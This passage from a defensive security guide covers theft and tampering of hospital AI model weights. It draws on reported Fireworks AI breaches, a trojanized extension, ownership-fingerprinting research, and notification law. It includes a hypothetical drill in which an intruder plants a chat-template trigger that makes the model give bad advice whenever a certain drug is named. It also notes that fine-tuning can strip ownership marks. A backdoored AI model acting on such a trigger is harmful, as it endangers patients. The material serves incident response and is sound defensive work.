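The intruders reached model weights, although Fireworks at first reported no evidence of access to customers' models. TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers* quotes the later correction, in which Fireworks admitted "impact to secrets, datasets, and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts. Cybernews' *Uber confirms data breach exposing thousands of drivers’ personal information* and 杨 list model weights among the data in the updated bulletin. A customer should ask how far its model's training had got, since a late checkpoint can be almost as useful as the finished model.

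Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) links the incomplete models to the early October breach. By that account, 34 days passed between the discovery and Fireworks' public admission that the breach affected models, although the company may have told some of the models' owners sooner. Notion learned 13 days after the second breach that its customers' data might be involved.

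Fireworks' customers had few ways to protect themselves. Uber had set up alerts for unauthorised access to its data there, but they didn't go off because the intruder used Fireworks' own credentials, according to UA.News' *Uber reports data breach affecting nearly 150,000 drivers*. Fireworks encrypted stored models and adapters, but its *Data security* states that it offered no client-side encryption, in which customers encrypt files before uploading them. The hospital has more control on its own premises, but when a backup or logging company it hires first notifies it of a breach, it should treat an early "no evidence" statement as provisional and replace the credentials it shared with that company that same day.

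### If somebody changed the weights

A theft can lead to tampering weeks later. Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension* reports that Cursor, a coding-tool company, had given Fireworks a key to a read-only data store. An intruder used the key to copy the data and found other credentials in it. The intruder later used a stolen internal credential to put an altered version of an Anthropic extension on Cursor's marketplace, where it stayed for about 11 hours and reached up to 5,000 users. If the hospital finds only unauthorised reads, it should still check whether the intruder read anything that could give them write access.

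CNA's *Cursor says up to 5,000 users affected by tampered Claude Code extension* reports that Cursor removed the altered version, shut the whole marketplace as a precaution and rebuilt it before reopening. The hospital's procedure begins the same way:

1. **Withdraw the model.** Stop sending questions to it at the gateway and tell clinical staff why. Leave the servers on until an engineer has copied their memory.
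2. **Keep the altered copy.** Store it encrypted, with its hash, where no server can load it. Comparing it with the approved version may reveal the trigger or the purpose of the change.
3. **Restore a verified version from separate storage.** First close the intruder's way in and rebuild any server they controlled. Check the restored files against the offline manifest, because the intruder may also have changed the backups.
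4. **Find when the change began.** Look for the first unexplained write, and for the first time a server loaded the files after it.
5. **Review the outputs and actions since then.** Start with answers that could have affected treatment. If the model can use software tools, check what it sent, changed or ordered.
6. **Replace the signing key if the intruder could have used it.** Until then, each server should accept only the one version whose manifest hash an administrator has stored on it.

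If the logs don't go back far enough, storage snapshots can help narrow down when the tampering began. With 14 nightly snapshots, an engineer can check one in the middle, then repeat the process in the older half if the files are already altered or in the newer half if they aren't. This takes at most four checks if the intruder changed the files once and left them that way.

### What the hospital can and cannot undo

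Restoring a clean copy of the weights ends the tampering on the server, but it doesn't correct letters doctors have already signed or doses patients have already received. Reviewing the model's past answers therefore usually takes much longer than the repair.

Once a thief has a readable copy of the weights, nobody can undo the theft. The thief can duplicate the files in minutes and can't prove that no copy remains, even by returning the drive or promising to delete them. A new encryption key protects only the copies the hospital makes from then on.

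If the thief took encrypted files but never obtained the data key, the hospital should encrypt the live model and the backups under new keys, confirm that they work, and then erase every copy of the old wrapping key so that nobody can steal it later to open the stolen files.

### Testing whether a suspicious model is a copy

If a suspicious model appears on a download site, the hospital can compare its hashes with those in the signed manifest. A match proves that it is the same file. But quantizing or retraining a model changes its hashes, and the hospital can't check the files of a model that runs behind somebody else's online service.

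Researchers have developed ownership tests for these cases. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) distinguishes watermarking, which builds a mark into a model, from fingerprinting, which finds questions that an unmodified model answers distinctively. Many researchers call both fingerprints. The usual measure is the fingerprint success rate, which *DNF* (2026) defines as the share of test prompts that produce the expected answer.

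Fine-tuning can remove a mark. In tests reported in *KinGuard* (2026), fine-tuning for two passes through ordinary training data erased one older mark and made another unreliable. KinGuard's own mark, which the model learns as a body of knowledge instead of a set of trigger phrases, lasted better.

*The Shape of Ownership* (2026) reports detecting a mark called PROSE in all 57 tests on three models, including after fine-tuning. None of three unmarked models produced a false match, but three models are too few to support an accusation. A test that wrongly matched 60% of unmarked models would still have a 6% chance of matching none of the three.

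The tests also don't show how somebody got the model. In the PROSE experiments, a new model trained on a marked model's answers could inherit the mark. A match may therefore mean that somebody stole the hospital's files or trained an imitation on answers from the model's ordinary service. It doesn't identify the thief either, unless the owner put a different mark in each recipient's copy.

Another kind of test is possible if the hospital has the suspect model's weights. *SELF* (2025) calculates a fingerprint from the weights, and the fingerprint stayed close to the original even after fine-tuning heavy enough to damage the model. That durability is a problem for the hospital because the fingerprint might also match another hospital's fine-tune of the same public base model. *Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks for Ownership Protection* (2026) describes the task as telling a modified copy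 from a model trained from scratch, but the other hospital's model is neither.

The hospital should therefore try any ownership test on the public base model and on several unrelated fine-tunes of it. It could also add a few invented letters to its training data, each with a random ten-digit reference number, and would then need to confirm that its own model can reproduce the numbers. Another model would have a one in ten billion chance of guessing a given number in one attempt, so several correct numbers would be strong evidence of copying. None of these tests can find a copy that a thief uses privately.

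### Whom to notify, and by when

The deadlines below apply if the stolen weights contain personal data. The GDPR is the European Union's data-protection law.

| Whom to notify | When the duty applies | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Data-protection authority (GDPR) | Unless a risk to people is unlikely | 72 hours after becoming aware |
| Patients (GDPR) | If the risk to them is high | Without undue delay |
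| Patients (HIPAA) | After a breach of unsecured health information | Without unreasonable delay, and within 60 days of discovery |
| US health department (HIPAA) | After the same breach | Within 60 days of discovery if it affects 500 people or more; otherwise within 60 days of the end of the year |
| Customers, partners and insurers | As each contract provides | Often one to three days |

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the 72-hour deadline to 96 hours and limiting that reporting duty to high-risk breaches, so the hospital should check which rule is in force. Under both laws, proper encryption can remove the duty to inform patients if the thief doesn't have the key, so the investigators' finding about the key can determine whether thousands of people must be notified.

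The GDPR's definition of a breach also includes unauthorised alteration of personal data, so tampering with a model that contains patient text may have to be reported. If the altered model gave harmful advice, rules on patient safety or medical devices may require another report.

When a supplier is breached, its customer may have to notify the people affected. Uber cut its connections to Fireworks as soon as it learned of the breach, and its letters to drivers are dated 10 November, 32 days later. It informed 149,346 people, according to UA.News. Bot Mutiny's *Fireworks AI Sued Over Uber Driver Data Breach* (2026) reports that one former driver has since sued Fireworks in a proposed class action. The claims are still allegations.

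The hospital's contracts should require suppliers to report suspected unauthorised access and to send updates as they learn more, because waiting for confirmation may take weeks. The hospital's licence for the vendor's radiology model will probably require the hospital to report any sign of tampering with the servers, even when no patient data are involved.

Laws on frontier models, the most powerful general-purpose models, probably don't add to the hospital's duties. California's SB 53 covers developers who train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and the EU's AI Act presumes the systemic risk that brings its strictest duties for general-purpose models above 10²⁵. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six calculations per weight per token:

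- Base model, 15 trillion tokens: 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10²⁴
- Hospital's fine-tuning, 100 million tokens: 6 × 70 billion × 100 million = 4.2 × 10¹⁹

Even the base model is below both thresholds. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, is also aimed at large developers. Other parts of the AI Act may still apply to a hospital that uses AI in patient care.

### A timed run through the hospital's response

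In this hypothetical exercise, an intruder has taken over one of the four GPU servers, switched off its signature check and loaded an altered chat template from its local drive. The template makes the model give bad advice whenever a question names a certain drug. The intruder returns in the early hours of Saturday to steal the adapter.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Tuesday 23:40 | Server 3 restarts with the altered template. The key service logs an extra key release, but nobody follows it up |
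| Saturday 02:10 | The 0.4 GB adapter leaves through the gateway in under a minute |
| 02:12 | The traffic alert calls the on-call security manager |
| 02:20 | The network team blocks outgoing traffic, the manager withdraws the model, and the wards switch to their paper procedure |
| 02:45 | An engineer starts copying server 3's memory and drive |
| 03:30 | The shared files match the offline manifest, but server 3's template doesn't |
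| 04:00 | The logs confirm that the adapter left in readable form. The 72 hours start |
| 06:30 | Three rebuilt servers, with the flaw repaired and new credentials, load the verified version and pass their tests. The service resumes |
| 10:00 | Reviewers have found the affected answers and started calling the doctors who received them |
| Monday 15:00 | The hospital notifies the authority, 59 hours after the clock started |

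The altered template ran for just under 75 hours, or 3.1 days. Staff ask 4,000 questions a day, so server 3 answered about 1,000 of them:

- 3.1 × 1,000 = 3,100 answers from server 3
- 3,100 × 0.005 = about 16 that involve the drug

The reviewers can find those 16 quickly because the engineer kept the altered template, which names the drug. Without the template, they would have to read all 3,100 answers. They should still check a sample of the rest, in case the intruder also changed the weights in memory.

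The hospital cannot get the stolen adapter back. Its earlier test found recognisable text from 30 patients in the adapter, but a thief with better methods might recover more. The data-protection officer therefore has to consider everyone whose letters were used to train it.

If somebody had investigated the extra key release at eight o'clock on Wednesday morning, the hospital would have had about 350 answers to review, probably two of them about the drug, and could have shut the intruder out before the adapter was stolen. Responding faster on Saturday would not have prevented the theft, which happened two minutes before the phone rang.
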